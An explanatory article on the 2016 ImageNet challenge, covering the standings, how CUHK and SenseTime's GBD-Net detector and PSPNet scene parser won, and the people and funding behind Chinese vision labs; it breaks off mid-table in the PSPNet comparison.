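# CUHK and SenseTime's ImageNet 2016 wins and the rise of Chinese computer vision laboratories

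## The 2016 ImageNet challenge and how Chinese groups came to win it

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. In September 2016, teams from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and SenseTime, a start-up that CUHK's Tang Xiaoou co-founded in 2014, came first in object detection and scene parsing. Groups from mainland China won most of the other tasks.

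University and company researchers used the contest to compare their progress. Szegedy (2014), writing for Google in *Building a deeper understanding of images*, called it the largest academic challenge in the field. Google's team had just won image classification and one of the two detection rankings. A year later, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory won classification and the main detection ranking.

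### How the contest worked

Entrants trained their programs on labelled photographs and tested them on others whose labels the organisers withheld, so a program that had only memorised its training images would do badly. ImageNet (2016) allowed each team five entries per task, which limited how far teams could tune their programs to the test images by trial and error. Teams that added their own data were ranked separately from those that used only the data provided.

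The 2016 contest had five tasks:

- **Classification and localization:** name the object in a photograph, out of 1,000 categories, and draw a box round it. A program had five guesses.
- **Object detection:** draw a box round every object from 200 categories and name it.
- **Object detection from video:** do the same for 30 categories in film clips. A second ranking covered teams that also tracked each object from frame to frame.
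- **Scene classification:** name the kind of place, out of 365, again with five guesses.
- **Scene parsing**, new that year: give every pixel one of 150 labels, such as sky, road or bed.

Nearly all the entrants used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over an image in successive layers to build up features. Most first pretrained a network on a large general task, usually the 1,000-category one, and then adjusted it to the task at hand. A final entry could be a single model or an ensemble of several models whose outputs the team averaged.

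Both detection and parsing rely on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a true box is 10 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 2 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. With an error of 4 pixels, they share 60 out of 140 and the IoU falls to 0.43. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) explains that a box in detection counts as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, so the second box would be a miss.

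For each category, the organisers then plotted precision (the share of a program's boxes that are right) against recall (the share of the true objects it found). The area under that curve is the average precision, and its mean over all categories is the mean average precision, or mAP. First place in detection went to the team that did best in the most categories, but people usually quote mAP. For parsing, the organisers averaged the share of pixels labelled correctly with the mean IoU over the 150 classes.

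### The 2016 standings

Nanyang Technological University (2016) counted 85 teams in that year's contest. The main results in ImageNet's official standings were these:

| Task | Winner | Score | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, provided data | CUImage (CUHK and SenseTime) | 66.3 mAP, best in 109 of 200 categories | Hikvision, 65.3 mAP |
| Detection, extra data | CUImage | 66.0 mAP, best in 176 of 200 categories | Trimps-Soushen, 61.7 mAP |
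| Localization, provided data | Trimps-Soushen | 7.7% error | Hikvision, 8.7% |
| Classification, provided data | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% error | ResNeXt, 3.03% |
| Video detection, provided data | NUIST | 80.8 mAP | CUVideo, 76.8 mAP |
| Video detection with tracking, provided data | CUVideo (CUHK and SenseTime) | 55.9 mAP | NUIST, 54.9 mAP |
| Scene classification | Hikvision | 9.0% error | MW, 10.2% |
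| Scene parsing | SenseCUSceneParsing (SenseTime and CUHK) | 57.2 | Adelaide, 56.7 |

Trimps-Soushen came from the Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, the ministry in charge of the police. Hikvision makes surveillance cameras. NUIST is the Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, and MW was a pair of researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University. In the rankings with extra data, Trimps-Soushen won localization again and NUIST won video detection both with and without tracking.

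Two of the wins were very close. In classification, the runner-up was ResNeXt, a team from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego. Its error rate was 3.03%, against the winner's 2.99%. On a test set of 100,000 photographs, that gap was forty images, and a different set of photographs might well have reversed the order. CU-DeepLink, another team from CUHK and SenseTime, finished eleven images behind ResNeXt. In parsing, the University of Adelaide finished half a point behind the winner.

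Detection was less close, at least between Chinese teams and the rest. Twenty-one teams entered the provided-data track, at least eleven of which worked mainly at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The top five by mAP were all Chinese, though one, led by the internet security firm Qihoo 360 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had partners in Singapore. NUIST, in fifth place, scored 60.9, and the sixth-placed team scored 55.4. In the 2015 ImageNet standings, three of the top five teams had been in China, and the highest-placed of those three was Microsoft's.

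No detection team listed a large American laboratory such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook as its affiliation. Facebook's researchers submitted only classification results, without bounding boxes. Qualcomm, which came second in detection in 2015, did not return.

Google had put its effort into another contest, COCO (Common Objects in Context), which has fewer categories than ImageNet's detection task but more crowded pictures. The two contests shared a workshop in Amsterdam on 9 October 2016, where Wanli Ouyang presented the CUHK detector in the same session as Jonathan Huang of Google, according to the programme (ImageNet, 2016). *G-RMI Object Detection* (Korattikara, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's entry, which won the COCO detection contest. *Translation-aware Fully Convolutional Instance Segmentation* (Li, Qi and colleagues) describes the system that won COCO's segmentation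 contest, in which a program must trace the outline of each object. Li and Qi, the two lead authors, were interns at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

CUImage came first among the teams that entered, and its score beat Microsoft's winning score from the year before by four points. However, the ImageNet standings do not show whether it was better than Google's detector of that autumn.

### Tang's laboratory in Hong Kong

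Tang Xiaoou earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved to CUHK, and founded its Multimedia Laboratory in 2001. From 2005 to 2008 he worked at Microsoft Research Asia. His laboratory adopted deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) early, and much of its first work in the field dealt with images of people. In 2013 Wanli Ouyang and Xiaogang Wang published a deep network for detecting pedestrians. In 2014 Tang's group announced a face-recognition program that did better than people on a standard test.

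The group called its face networks DeepID and named its 2014 entry in ImageNet's detection task DeepID-Net. The entry built on R-CNN, a Berkeley detector that cuts candidate regions out of an image and runs a CNN on each. According to CUHK MMLab, the team added a layer to handle objects whose parts shift and bend, and averaged models it had deliberately trained in different ways. It also changed the pretraining so that the network learned from boxed objects in the 1,000-category data as well as whole images. Together, these steps raised the score on validation images from 31.0 to 45 mAP.

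DeepID-Net placed second in ImageNet's 2014 ranking of entries that used extra data, with 40.7 mAP against 43.9 for Google's GoogLeNet and 34.5 for Berkeley's R-CNN entry. The 2016 CUImage team included Ouyang, Wang and their student Xingyu Zeng, and it reused the 2014 pretraining method.

The laboratory did worse in detection the next year. CUImage came third on provided data with 52.7 mAP, just behind Qualcomm's 53.6 and more than nine points behind the 62.1 of Microsoft Research Asia, which was best in 194 of the 200 categories. CUVideo won the video detection task, which was new in 2015 and which Microsoft did not enter, on provided data with 67.8 mAP, taking 28 of the 30 categories. By then the laboratory was among the stronger ones in the world, but nothing in its record suggested that it could make up nine points on Microsoft in a year.

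### What Microsoft's Beijing laboratory supplied

Any group could gain most of the missing points after December 2015, when Microsoft Research Asia published the network behind its win. ResNet is a very deep CNN whose layers add corrections to their input instead of computing a new representation from scratch, which made it practical to train networks with a hundred or more layers. The same group had also published Faster R-CNN, which uses a dedicated network to find candidate regions, replacing the slowest part of older detectors.

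The 2016 entries relied heavily on this work. CUImage used a 269-layer network, and SenseCUSceneParsing used ResNets of 101, 152 and 269 layers. Hikvision built its detector on Faster R-CNN and a variant of the 101-layer ResNet. Even so, most groups only matched Microsoft's 2015 result. Its score of 62.1 would have placed third in 2016, behind CUImage and Hikvision and just ahead of Trimps-Soushen. The comparison is rough because the organisers replaced part of the test set between the two years.

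Published methods explain how so many teams could get close. They explain less well why so many of those teams were Chinese, since laboratories in Europe and America could read the same papers. Part of the answer may be people. In early 2015 Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, described the four members of the Beijing vision team at the moment when their program first beat the estimated human error rate on ImageNet classification, 4.94% against 5.1%:

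- Jian Sun had taken all three of his degrees at Xi'an Jiaotong University and had been at the laboratory for a dozen years.
- Kaiming He, then 30, had written his doctorate under Tang at CUHK.
- Xiangyu Zhang was an intern from Xi'an Jiaotong University.
- Shaoqing Ren was an intern from the University of Science and Technology of China.

The same four wrote the ResNet paper at the end of that year. An American company paid for the work, but the researchers had trained at Chinese universities, and two were still students there. People moved between the laboratory and CUHK in both directions. Tang went to Microsoft for three years, and his student Kaiming He went there to work. By September 2016 Kaiming He had left for Facebook, where he was one of the four members of ResNeXt, the American team that came within forty images of winning classification.

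These few careers show that a path existed, but not how many people took it. The 2016 standings suggest that the winners came from a large group of people trying the same thing. Besides the eleven detection teams, Chinese universities as different as Tsinghua, Sun Yat-sen, Wuhan and Ocean University of China sent entries, many of them from students and many far down the table. A team of five students from Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen noted that it was their first contest.

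Baidu, the search company, was the best-known Chinese AI company of the time. Eckel mentions it as Microsoft's nearest rival in early 2015, with a claimed classification error of 5.33%. In June 2015 the organisers asked Baidu not to take part for twelve months, after finding that its team had sent results to the test server far more often than the twice a week the rules allowed. A team that can try many versions against the hidden labels will find some that fit those particular images by luck, so its score overstates how well the program would do on new ones. Baidu apologised. No team in the 2016 standings listed Baidu as an affiliation.

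### Who staffed and paid for the 2016 entries

Professors, students and SenseTime employees worked together on the CUHK entries, and many of them were on more than one team. CUImage listed 22 members without giving their affiliations. CUVideo listed 16 from CUHK and SenseTime, twelve of whom were also on CUImage. Of CU-DeepLink's 21 members and supervisors, 17 belonged to Tang's laboratory and four to SenseTime. The six-person parsing team had four members from CUHK, Jianping Shi from SenseTime, and Hengshuang Zhao, who was affiliated with both. Tang is not named on any of these lists.

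The CUHK teams' funding is harder to trace because they named no funder, whereas some Korean teams thanked a ministry or a company. SenseTime contributed at least staff time. It also helped build Parrots, the system CU-DeepLink used to train its networks, some of them more than 500 layers deep. The team had written Parrots from scratch to spread training over many machines. CUImage and CUVideo used a version of the Berkeley program Caffe that Yuanjun Xiong of CUHK had adapted to run on several graphics processors (GPUs) at once.

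Hardware of this kind mattered a good deal. For scene classification, Hikvision trained more than 20 networks in two months on a new GPU cluster, and a team from Singapore, Qihoo 360 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used forty GPUs for three days on each of its four models. Vladimir Iglovikov, who entered alone with one graphics card and five days, had an error of 35.5%, compared with Hikvision's 9.0%. Researchers at Samsung's Beijing centre wrote that a shortage of time and GPUs had limited them to three models. In 2016 university laboratories were finding it difficult to compete at the top without a company's backing.

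Several of the Chinese winners also had a practical reason to care about finding objects in pictures. Hikvision sold cameras, and according to Shao's *What can we get from the bounding box?*, the centre behind Trimps-Soushen had the mission of supporting "smart policing". Its video system could distinguish more than 1,200 types of vehicle, and police had used it in dozens of major cases. Customers such as the police gave these groups steady work on the problems set in the contest. In 2015 Trimps-Soushen came second in localization, fourth in video detection and in scene classification, and seventh in still-image detection. It then cut its localization error from 12.3% to 7.7% in a year. The contest results don't show how much the work for customers added to these groups' scores, compared with better hardware or more people.

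### The last contest, in 2017

The organisers held the challenge once more, in 2017. Park and colleagues counted 115 entries that year, down from 172 in 2016, after growth from 35 in 2010. Shanghai Daily's *China scores at AI competition* reported a field of 25 organisations from seven countries. The two scene tasks were gone, and neither CUHK nor SenseTime appears in ImageNet's 2017 standings under any of their earlier team names.

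Scores kept rising in 2017 without CUHK and SenseTime. BDAT, a team from NUIST and Imperial College London, won detection with 73.2 mAP, seven points above CUImage's score, although the organisers had added 5,500 new test images. The team cited the CUHK detector among the work it had drawn on. WMW, from the Chinese self-driving company Momenta and the University of Oxford, lowered the classification error to 2.25%. The National University of Singapore and Qihoo 360 won localization with an error of 6.2%. Imperial College and the University of Sydney won video detection with 81.7 mAP, and the version with tracking with 64.1.

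Three of these four winning teams included an institution in China, and all four included one outside it. Jiankang Deng, then at Imperial College, was on two of them, the teams that won still-image and video detection in 2017. He had entered from Sydney and Nanjing in 2015 and with NUIST in 2016. Careers like his had made "Chinese group" a loose description, and it fits the 2016 winners from CUHK and SenseTime better than the later winners.

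By 2017 the best classifiers made fewer than half as many errors as people were estimated to make, and the organisers ended the series that July with a workshop. The workshop's programme, ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc*, also included recent work by the winners of earlier years.

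## How CUImage won object detection

CUImage's detector first picked out about 300 boxes in each photograph that might hold an object. A very deep network then named the contents of each box and corrected its edges. The final entry averaged six such models. Zeng, Ouyang and colleagues (2016) described the system in *Crafting GBD-Net for Object Detection* a month after the contest and released the code. They also named SenseTime and Hong Kong's Research Grants Council as their funders, which they had not done in the contest entry.

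The team measured each part's contribution with ablations, experiments that add or remove one part at a time. For these, they split ImageNet's validation images into two halves, trained on the first half and the ordinary training images, and tested on the second half, called val2. Scores in this section are mAP on val2 unless stated otherwise.

### Finding the candidate boxes

R-CNN took about 2,000 candidate regions per image from a separate program that grouped neighbouring patches of pixels. Faster R-CNN (2015) replaced that program with a region proposal network, which slides over the image and scores boxes of preset shapes by how likely they are to hold an object.

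CRAFT, a method from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, adds a second check on proposed boxes. In *CRAFT Objects from Images*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2016) argued that a region proposal network learns to respond to features such as colourful patches and closed edges, so many of its boxes contain things that only resemble objects. CRAFT passes the 2,000 best boxes to a larger network, which classifies each as object or background, and keeps fewer than 300. In training, a box counted as an object only if its IoU with a true object's box was above 0.7, and as background only if it was below 0.3. With 300 boxes per image, the second check raised recall, here the share of true objects that at least one box covers, from 89.9% to 92.4%. The older grouping program needed 2,000 boxes to reach 92.1%.

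CRAFT's first two authors, Bin Yang and Junjie Yan, were both at SenseTime by October 2016, and CUImage used an improved version of their method. The team cropped training images at random so that the network saw objects of all sizes about equally often. It tested each image at many sizes, which helped with objects only 20 to 50 pixels long. It also used half its GPUs to train on boxes with objects and the other half to train on background boxes, which would otherwise have dominated training. These changes brought recall to 94.8% with 150 boxes. Adding boxes from LocNet, which Gidaris and Komodakis published in 2016, brought recall to 95.3% with 300 boxes.

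### Classifying each box

For the next step the team used Fast R-CNN, which Ross Girshick published in 2015. It runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and then cuts out the features under each box, whereas R-CNN ran a CNN on every region. Boxes differ in size but the later layers need an input of fixed size, so Fast R-CNN divides each cut-out into a grid with a fixed number of cells and keeps the largest value in each, a step called region-of-interest pooling. The remaining layers turn the grid into a score for each category and four corrections to the box's position and size. CUImage pooled after the 234th of its 269 layers.

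When the team switched to Fast R-CNN, the laboratory's 2014 method of pretraining on boxed objects at first did worse than pretraining on whole images. In a small test network called Inception-v2, the two methods gave 48.4 and 49.1 mAP respectively. R-CNN had resized the pixels of each region, but Fast R-CNN resizes features in a pooling step, which the pretraining had not included. Once the team added that step to pretraining, boxed objects gave 49.9 mAP.

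### How GBD-Net combines four views of a box

A candidate box often covers only part of an object, and whether it is correct can depend on what lies outside it. A box that fits tightly around a rabbit's head is correct if a hedge hides the rest of the animal, because the true box also covers only the head. If the whole rabbit is visible, the same candidate overlaps too little with the true box (its IoU is too low) and counts as a miss. A detector can avoid this mistake by using a wider area, but then it loses detail, such as the ear shape that distinguishes a rabbit from a hamster.

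GBD-Net, the gated bi-directional network, takes features from four regions around each candidate box. For a box 100 pixels wide, padding values of -0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.7 give regions 80, 120, 180 and 270 pixels wide with the same centre. The detector pools each region to a grid of the same size, 14 cells across in the test network, so the wider regions add context but lose resolution. A cell covers roughly 6 pixels of the image in the narrowest region and 19 in the widest, where the candidate spans only about five cells. The detector scored 46.3 with either of the two narrowest regions alone, 46.0 with the third and 45.2 with the widest. An early version of GBD-Net that used all four scored 48.9.

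The network combines the regions by adding filtered features from each one to its neighbours, which the team calls passing messages. Let $x_i$ be the features of region $i$, numbered from 1 for the narrowest to 4 for the widest. Leaving out constant terms, the version entered in the contest computes:

$$u_i = \sigma(A_i * x_i) + g_i \, \sigma(B_i * u_{i-1}), \qquad g_i = s(C_i * x_{i-1})$$

$$d_i = \sigma(A'_i * x_i) + g'_i \, \sigma(B'_i * d_{i+1}), \qquad g'_i = s(C'_i * x_{i+1})$$

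$$y_i = x_i + \beta \max(u_i, d_i)$$

The letters $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for learned filters, and the star stands for convolution. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first line passes information outward, from narrow regions to wide ones, and the second passes it inward. The narrowest region receives no outward message, and the widest receives no inward one. The third line takes the larger of the two results at each position, scales it by $\beta$ and adds it to the original features, which pass through unchanged along what the team calls the identity path.

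The gates, $g_i$ and $g'_i$, control how much of each message gets through. In the paper's example, a girl wears rabbit ears. Ears in a narrow region would normally strengthen the evidence for a rabbit's head in a wider one, but here the girl's face shows that the ears are a costume. Each gate filter covers a 3×3 block of cells so that it can respond to a face next to the ears.

In an invented example, a feature for "rabbit's head" has the value 2, its own filtered value is 1, and the message from the ears is 3. For a real rabbit, the gate's filter might give +2. The sigmoid turns this into 0.88, so $u = 1 + 0.88 \times 3 = 3.64$. For the girl, the filter might give -2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.12, so $u = 1.36$. If the inward result $d$ is 1.2 in both cases, $u$ is the larger value each time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the output is $2 + 0.1 \times 3.64 = 2.36$ for the rabbit and 2.14 for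 the girl.

The small $\beta$ matters because the layers after GBD-Net come from a pretrained network, and large changes to their input make them hard to retrain. The test network scored 53.6 with a $\beta$ of 0.1, 52.0 with a $\beta$ of 1, and 49.4 without GBD-Net.

Tests without the gates give only weak support to the rabbit-ears explanation, that the gates help by blocking misleading messages. The early version scored 48.9 with gates. Without them, and with message filters that started from random values, it scored 42.3, worse than a plain network using a single region. But the ungated network reached 48.2 when the team started it from the filters of a trained GBD-Net. Most of the 6.6-point gap therefore came from the gates making the network easier to train, and blocking misleading messages accounts for the remaining 0.7 points. In a later manuscript, also called *Crafting GBD-Net for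 Object Detection*, the team likewise credits the gates with making the model trainable. The team did not publish the same test for the contest version, whose identity path also makes training easier.

GBD-Net as a whole improved detection on three datasets. It raised an Inception-v2 detector's score by 4.1 points on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories, and by 2.6 on COCO. On ImageNet, the gain shrank as the underlying network improved, from 3.7 points for Inception-v2 to 2.5 for a 152-layer ResNet and 2.2 for the 269-layer one. The team had reported the last figure as about 3 in the note it sent to ImageNet with its entry.

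### From 56.6 to 68

The team published its score after each addition, starting from a plain 269-layer ResNet with boxes from the original CRAFT:

| Addition | mAP | Gain | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 56.6 | | ResNet, December 2015; CRAFT, April 2016 |
| GBD-Net | 58.8 | 2.2 | The team, 2016 |
| Improved candidate boxes | 60.7 | 1.9 | The team, with LocNet, 2016 |
| Testing at five image sizes | 62.0 | 1.3 | Microsoft, 2014 |
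| Averaging with the mirror image | 62.7 | 0.7 | Common practice |
| Box voting | 63.3 | 0.6 | Gidaris and Komodakis, 2015 |
| Higher overlap limit for duplicates | 63.7 | 0.4 | Tuning by the team |
| Whole-image scores | 65.0 | 1.3 | CUHK's DeepID-Net, 2015 |
| Ensemble of six models | 68.0 | 3.0 | Common practice |

Box voting shifts each high-scoring box towards the boxes that overlap it, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of 1.3 points for it, but their running total rises by only 0.6, from 62.7 to 63.3, and the table above uses the running total. Non-maximum suppression deletes a box if it overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same category by more than the overlap limit, which the team raised from 0.3 to 0.4. The whole-image scores come from a separate network that predicts which of the 200 categories appear anywhere in the photograph.

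GBD-Net accounts for about a fifth of the 11.4 points. Its share might have differed if the team had added the parts in another order, because several of them use the same information. Whole-image scores, for instance, also supply context. The network's depth contributed more. Without any additions, the usual 101-layer ResNet scored 52.7, 3.9 points less than the 269-layer one. Part of that difference came from a rearranged ResNet layer and the random skipping of layers during training, two refinements that other groups had published in March 2016. Together they added 1.1 points to the 101-layer network.

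An automatic search picked six of ten models for the ensemble. Four were 269-layer ResNets with GBD-Net that differed in their pretraining or starting values. Without whole-image scores, the first model reached 63.5 and all four together reached 66.0. The fifth model came from CU-DeepLink, the sister team in the classification task, and raised the score to 66.8. The sixth, a 101-layer ResNet, added 0.1.

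CU-DeepLink had built its network, later named PolyNet, from Google's Inception modules, which apply filters of several sizes side by side. PolyNet groups several modules into one larger block and adds up their outputs, much as a polynomial adds up its terms. As the basis of a detector, PolyNet scored 56.5 and the 269-layer ResNet 56.6 with the same candidate boxes, according to the later manuscript. Yet PolyNet added 0.8 points to the ensemble, more than the fourth ResNet did. The most likely reason is that a network with a different design makes different mistakes, which averaging can cancel out.

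Of the high-scoring boxes that were still wrong, two thirds contained only background or an unlabelled object. Another 24% had the wrong category, and 10% were badly placed.

### What decided the win

Hikvision finished about a point behind CUImage with a much shallower network of 101 layers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Cascade Region Proposal and Global Context for Deep Object Detection*, measured how much each of Hikvision's changes contributed. The detector started at 52.6 mAP on val2, and the largest gain, 4.2 points, came from adding features pooled over the whole image. These features added only 0.1 points when the layers computing them started with random values instead of values copied from a pretrained network. Dogs, people and birds made up 36% of the objects in the training set, so the team showed the network all 200 categories equally often, which added another 2.5 points.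 Further changes to training and testing, many of which CUImage also used, brought the single model to 65.1 mAP.

On the hidden test images, the two teams' best single models were practically level, and only the ensembles separated them:

| | Best single model, test mAP | Ensemble, test mAP | Gain from ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUImage | 63.36 | 66.28 | 2.92 |
| Hikvision | 63.40 | 65.27 | 1.87 |

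GBD-Net helped CUImage match Hikvision, but the winning margin came from averaging several models, and probably from how varied those models were. PolyNet alone added 0.8 points on val2, nearly as much as the whole margin on the test images. Few other teams were large enough to have colleagues training 500-layer classifiers like PolyNet for a different task.

Both teams chose their settings using val2, which made their scores there too high. Each ensemble scored 1.7 points lower on the test images, so neither team had tuned its ensemble to val2 noticeably more than the other.

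Hikvision may also have missed an easy improvement. After the contest, Zhong and colleagues found that training the box finder and the classifier together had held the classifier back. Halving the weight of the box finder's errors in training added 0.9 points to an early version of their detector. They did not report the change's effect on the full system, but Hikvision had finished only 1.0 points behind CUImage.

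CUImage scored slightly lower with extra data, so extra data does not explain its win either. For the extra-data ranking, the team labelled 862 kinds of landmark, which are characteristic points on objects from the 200 categories. It trained a network to predict where each landmark lay in a candidate box and whether it was visible, then combined the landmark scores with the ordinary ones. This entry scored 66.0, against 66.3 for the entry without landmarks. The two ensembles may have differed in other ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the landmarks. Trimps-Soushen and NUIST, the other two teams that entered both rankings, also scored lower with extra data.

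Skill in combining known components made a much larger difference further down the table. In the later manuscript, Zeng and colleagues note that many 2016 entries did worse than the best of 2015 despite using the same network or a better one. They attribute this to implementation details, and the standings support them. A team called ToConcoctPellucid entered a single 101-layer ResNet with Faster R-CNN and scored 47.0 on the test images, while Hikvision, which started from the same published combination, scored 63.4. Much of what separated the leaders from the rest had therefore already been published, but as a dozen small choices that each group had to find, test and combine.

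### What later detectors kept

Some detectors still find boxes first and classify them afterwards. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Object Detection* (2019) places CRAFT in a line of cascades, detectors that filter or refine their boxes in successive stages, from the face detectors of Viola and Jones to Cascade R-CNN. Researchers still test new networks with a version of Cascade R-CNN that also outlines objects, as in *SF-Mamba* (2026). *LiSA* (2026) uses Mask R-CNN, another descendant of Fast R-CNN, for the same purpose.

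Most of today's most accurate detectors work differently. DETR, published in 2020, uses a transformer, a network in which every part of the image can use information from every other part, with weights that depend on the content. GBD-Net's gates did a more limited version of this, between four fixed regions. DETR also doesn't use preset box shapes or non-maximum suppression, so it has no overlap limit to tune.

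*RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector of this family that was the first to pass 60 points on COCO at real-time speed. COCO's measure is stricter than ImageNet's because it averages precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In 2017, Hikvision's single model scored 36.8 on this measure, and the best single model that Zhong and colleagues listed scored 37.3. The 2017 and 2025 scores come from different sets of COCO images, but the gap between them is far too large to be explained by that difference.

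Pretraining has grown in importance since 2016, when teams had to retrain their pretrained networks for detection. RF-DETR starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. *DINOv3* (2025) goes further by training a detector of 100 million parameters on top of DINOv2's 7-billion-parameter successor, which it leaves unchanged. The detector scores about 66 on COCO.

Some detectors no longer need a fixed list of categories and can find whatever a user describes in words. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that general-purpose language models that accept images have begun to locate objects too. Robinson and colleagues report that such systems still do poorly on categories rare in their pretraining without further training, and that many are too slow for real-time use.

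## How PSPNet won scene parsing

PSPNet, the pyramid scene parsing network, labels each pixel with the help of averages over the whole photograph and over large parts of it. These averages provide context. For example, an object surrounded by a river is more likely to be a boat. Six researchers from CUHK and SenseTime entered the network in the 2016 ImageNet scene parsing contest as SenseCUSceneParsing and won by less than half a point. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, describes the design and the experiments behind it.

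### The photographs and the score

The contest used ADE20K, a dataset of 20,210 photographs for training, 2,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single expert outlined and named the objects in every image. The expert was Adela Barriuso, and the work took a few years, according to Zhou's *Challenges for Deep Scene Understanding*. She marked 29 regions per image on average, while outside annotators marked about 16.

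The organisers kept the 150 classes that cover the most pixels. Objects such as cars and tables make up 115 of them, and the other 35 are "stuff" such as sky, wall and road, which has no definite shape. Stuff fills 61% of the pixels, so a program could label most pixels correctly and still miss nearly every small object. Mean IoU corrects for this by giving every class equal weight. PSPNet's contest score of 57.2 averaged its pixel accuracy of 74.7% and its mean IoU of 39.7.

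The labels are not fully consistent. Barriuso relabelled 61 of the images after six months, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences came in roughly equal parts from new names for the same thing, objects missed in one round, and outlines drawn differently.

### What earlier networks got wrong

Zhao and colleagues began by examining the mistakes of a fully convolutional network (FCN), the standard design for scene parsing at the time. An FCN is an image classifier whose last layers have been changed to score every class at every position, instead of giving one label for the whole image.

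In one photograph, the FCN labelled a boat on a river as a car because the two looked alike. In another, it labelled one tower partly as "building" and partly as "skyscraper". It also missed a pillow that had nearly the same colour and texture as the sheet under it. The team attributed many such errors to a lack of context. In theory, each position in a deep ResNet depends on the whole image, but earlier measurements had shown that only a much smaller area has real influence.

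### From photograph to labels

An ordinary ResNet halves an image's resolution five times, which would reduce a photograph of 480 by 480 pixels to a map of 15 by 15 cells, too coarse to outline a street lamp. PSPNet leaves out the last two halvings and keeps a map of 60 by 60 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels.

The pretrained filters would not work properly on this finer map, because neighbouring cells are closer together in the image than they were in pretraining. Dilated convolution solves this by spacing out the cells each filter uses. A 3×3 filter with a dilation of 2 uses every second cell, so its nine weights span a 5×5 area, and with a dilation of 4 they span a 9×9 area.

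Each of the 60 by 60 cells holds 2,048 numbers, called channels. The rest of the network works as follows:

1. It divides the map into grids of 1, 2, 3 and 6 bins a side and averages each channel within each bin. The bins are blocks of 60, 30, 20 and 10 cells a side.
2. A 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at one position, cuts each grid from 2,048 channels to 512.
3. Interpolation enlarges each grid to 60 by 60 again.
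4. The network joins the four enlarged grids to the original map, which makes 2,048 + 4 × 512 = 4,096 channels.
5. Further convolution turns these into 150 class scores per cell, and interpolation enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

For a cell on the boat, the original channels describe the hull. The finest grid adds a summary of a block 80 pixels wide, and the coarsest adds one of the whole scene, including the water and boathouse. Each summary is reduced to 512 channels, so the four together have as many channels as the local features.

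Four Microsoft researchers, who later wrote the ResNet paper, had already pooled over grids of several sizes in 2014 to classify whole images. Their network joined all the pooled values into one long list. PSPNet instead returns each average to the part of the image it came from.

### Training a very deep parser

In training, corrections start from the errors at the output and pass back through every layer, which makes very deep networks hard to adjust. The team therefore attached a second classifier after the ResNet's fourth stage and had it predict the same labels. Its error, the auxiliary loss, counted for 0.4 of the main one:

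$$L = L_{\text{main}} + 0.4 \, L_{\text{aux}}$$

The team removed the second classifier after training, so it added no computation when the network was in use. The exact weight made little difference, since all four values the team tried between 0.3 and 0.9 gave results within a quarter of a point of each other.

The number of images in each training step mattered much more. ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales every channel by its mean and spread over a batch of images. Scene parsing needs large images, so one GPU can hold only a few, too few for a reliable mean and spread. The team adapted Yuanjun Xiong's multi-GPU version of Caffe to compute these statistics over 16 images.

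Zhou and colleagues later tested this choice on a 50-layer PSPNet. It reached a mean IoU of 41.3 with batches of 16 images and 41.2 with batches of 4, but only 33.6 with batches of 2. Normalizing a batch of 16 two images at a time gave 34.0. Sharing the statistics between GPUs was therefore essential, although computing them over 4 images would have been enough.

### What each part added

Zhao and colleagues measured the parts on the validation images:

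| Addition | Mean IoU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer ResNet with dilated convolution | 34.28 | |
| Data augmentation | 35.82 | 1.54 |
| Auxiliary loss | 37.23 | 1.41 |
| Pyramid pooling | 41.68 | 4.45 |
| 269 layers instead of 50 | 43.81 | 2.13 |
| Multi-scale testing | 44.94 | 1.13 |

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, which in this case were mirrored, resized, slightly rotated or blurred. In multi-scale testing, the network labels several resized copies of a photograph, and the team averages the results.

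Pyramid pooling accounts for about two fifths of the total gain, a much larger share than GBD-Net had in CUImage's detector. Most of the gain from pyramid pooling came from its simplest part, a single average over the whole image, which raised the score from 37.23 to 40.07. This idea came from an earlier network, ParseNet. Adding the three finer grids raised the score to 41.07, and cutting the channels raised it to 41.68.

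Working in a large group helped the parsing team build its 269-layer network. The team thanked Tong Xiao and Gang Sun for helping to train the basic classifiers. Xiao was on both the parsing team and CUImage, which also used a 269-layer ResNet.

### Was PSPNet better than its closest rival?

The University of Adelaide came second. In *Wider or Deeper*, Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) argued that the deepest ResNets had too many layers to train effectively. They built a 38-layer ResNet with more channels per layer, and used neither pyramid pooling nor an auxiliary loss. In single-scale tests on the validation images, it reached a mean IoU of 43.73, against 43.81 for the 269-layer PSPNet.

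The two teams' main entries in ImageNet's standings were these:

| Entry | Training images | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| SenseCUSceneParsing, largest ensemble | Training and validation | 57.21 |
| SenseCUSceneParsing, ensemble | Training and validation | 57.05 |
| SenseCUSceneParsing, ensemble | Training only | 56.74 |
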